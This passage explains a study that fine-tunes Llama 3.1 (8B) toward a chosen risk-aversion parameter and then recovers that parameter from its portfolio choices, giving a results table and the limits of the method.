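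Buchanan and Foster ran a cleaner test by training a model towards a utility function they had chosen. They took Llama 3.1 (8B), whose risk aversion r was about 0.009, and adjusted it until its odds of choosing each portfolio matched those of an agent with a different r. For example, of the portfolios returning 5% and 12%, the riskier one returns 7 points more, but its risk term is 1,244 higher. With a target r of 0.0045, the riskier portfolio's utility is higher by 7 − 0.0045 × 1,244, or 1.4, so at β = 1 the trained model should choose it 80% of the time. The original model's fitted utility implies about 46%.

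The researchers then inferred r from choices between portfolios that they had not used in training:

| Target risk aversion | Inferred risk aversion | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Both estimates are close to their targets, but the gaps are more than three standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain them. Training also made both versions treat identical portfolios almost alike. The effect of adding an irrelevant third portfolio became smaller in one version and larger in the other.

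Inference was easy here because the observer knew the exact form of the utility function and had only two numbers to find. Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) and others have applied IRL to the objectives of language models more generally, where the observer doesn't have that advantage. The model was also tested on the same kind of question it was trained on. A model that has learned to give the right odds for "A" and "B" may not be cautious when it manages an account over many steps. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the preferences they measure persist when a model reasons at length or makes other kinds of economic decision.
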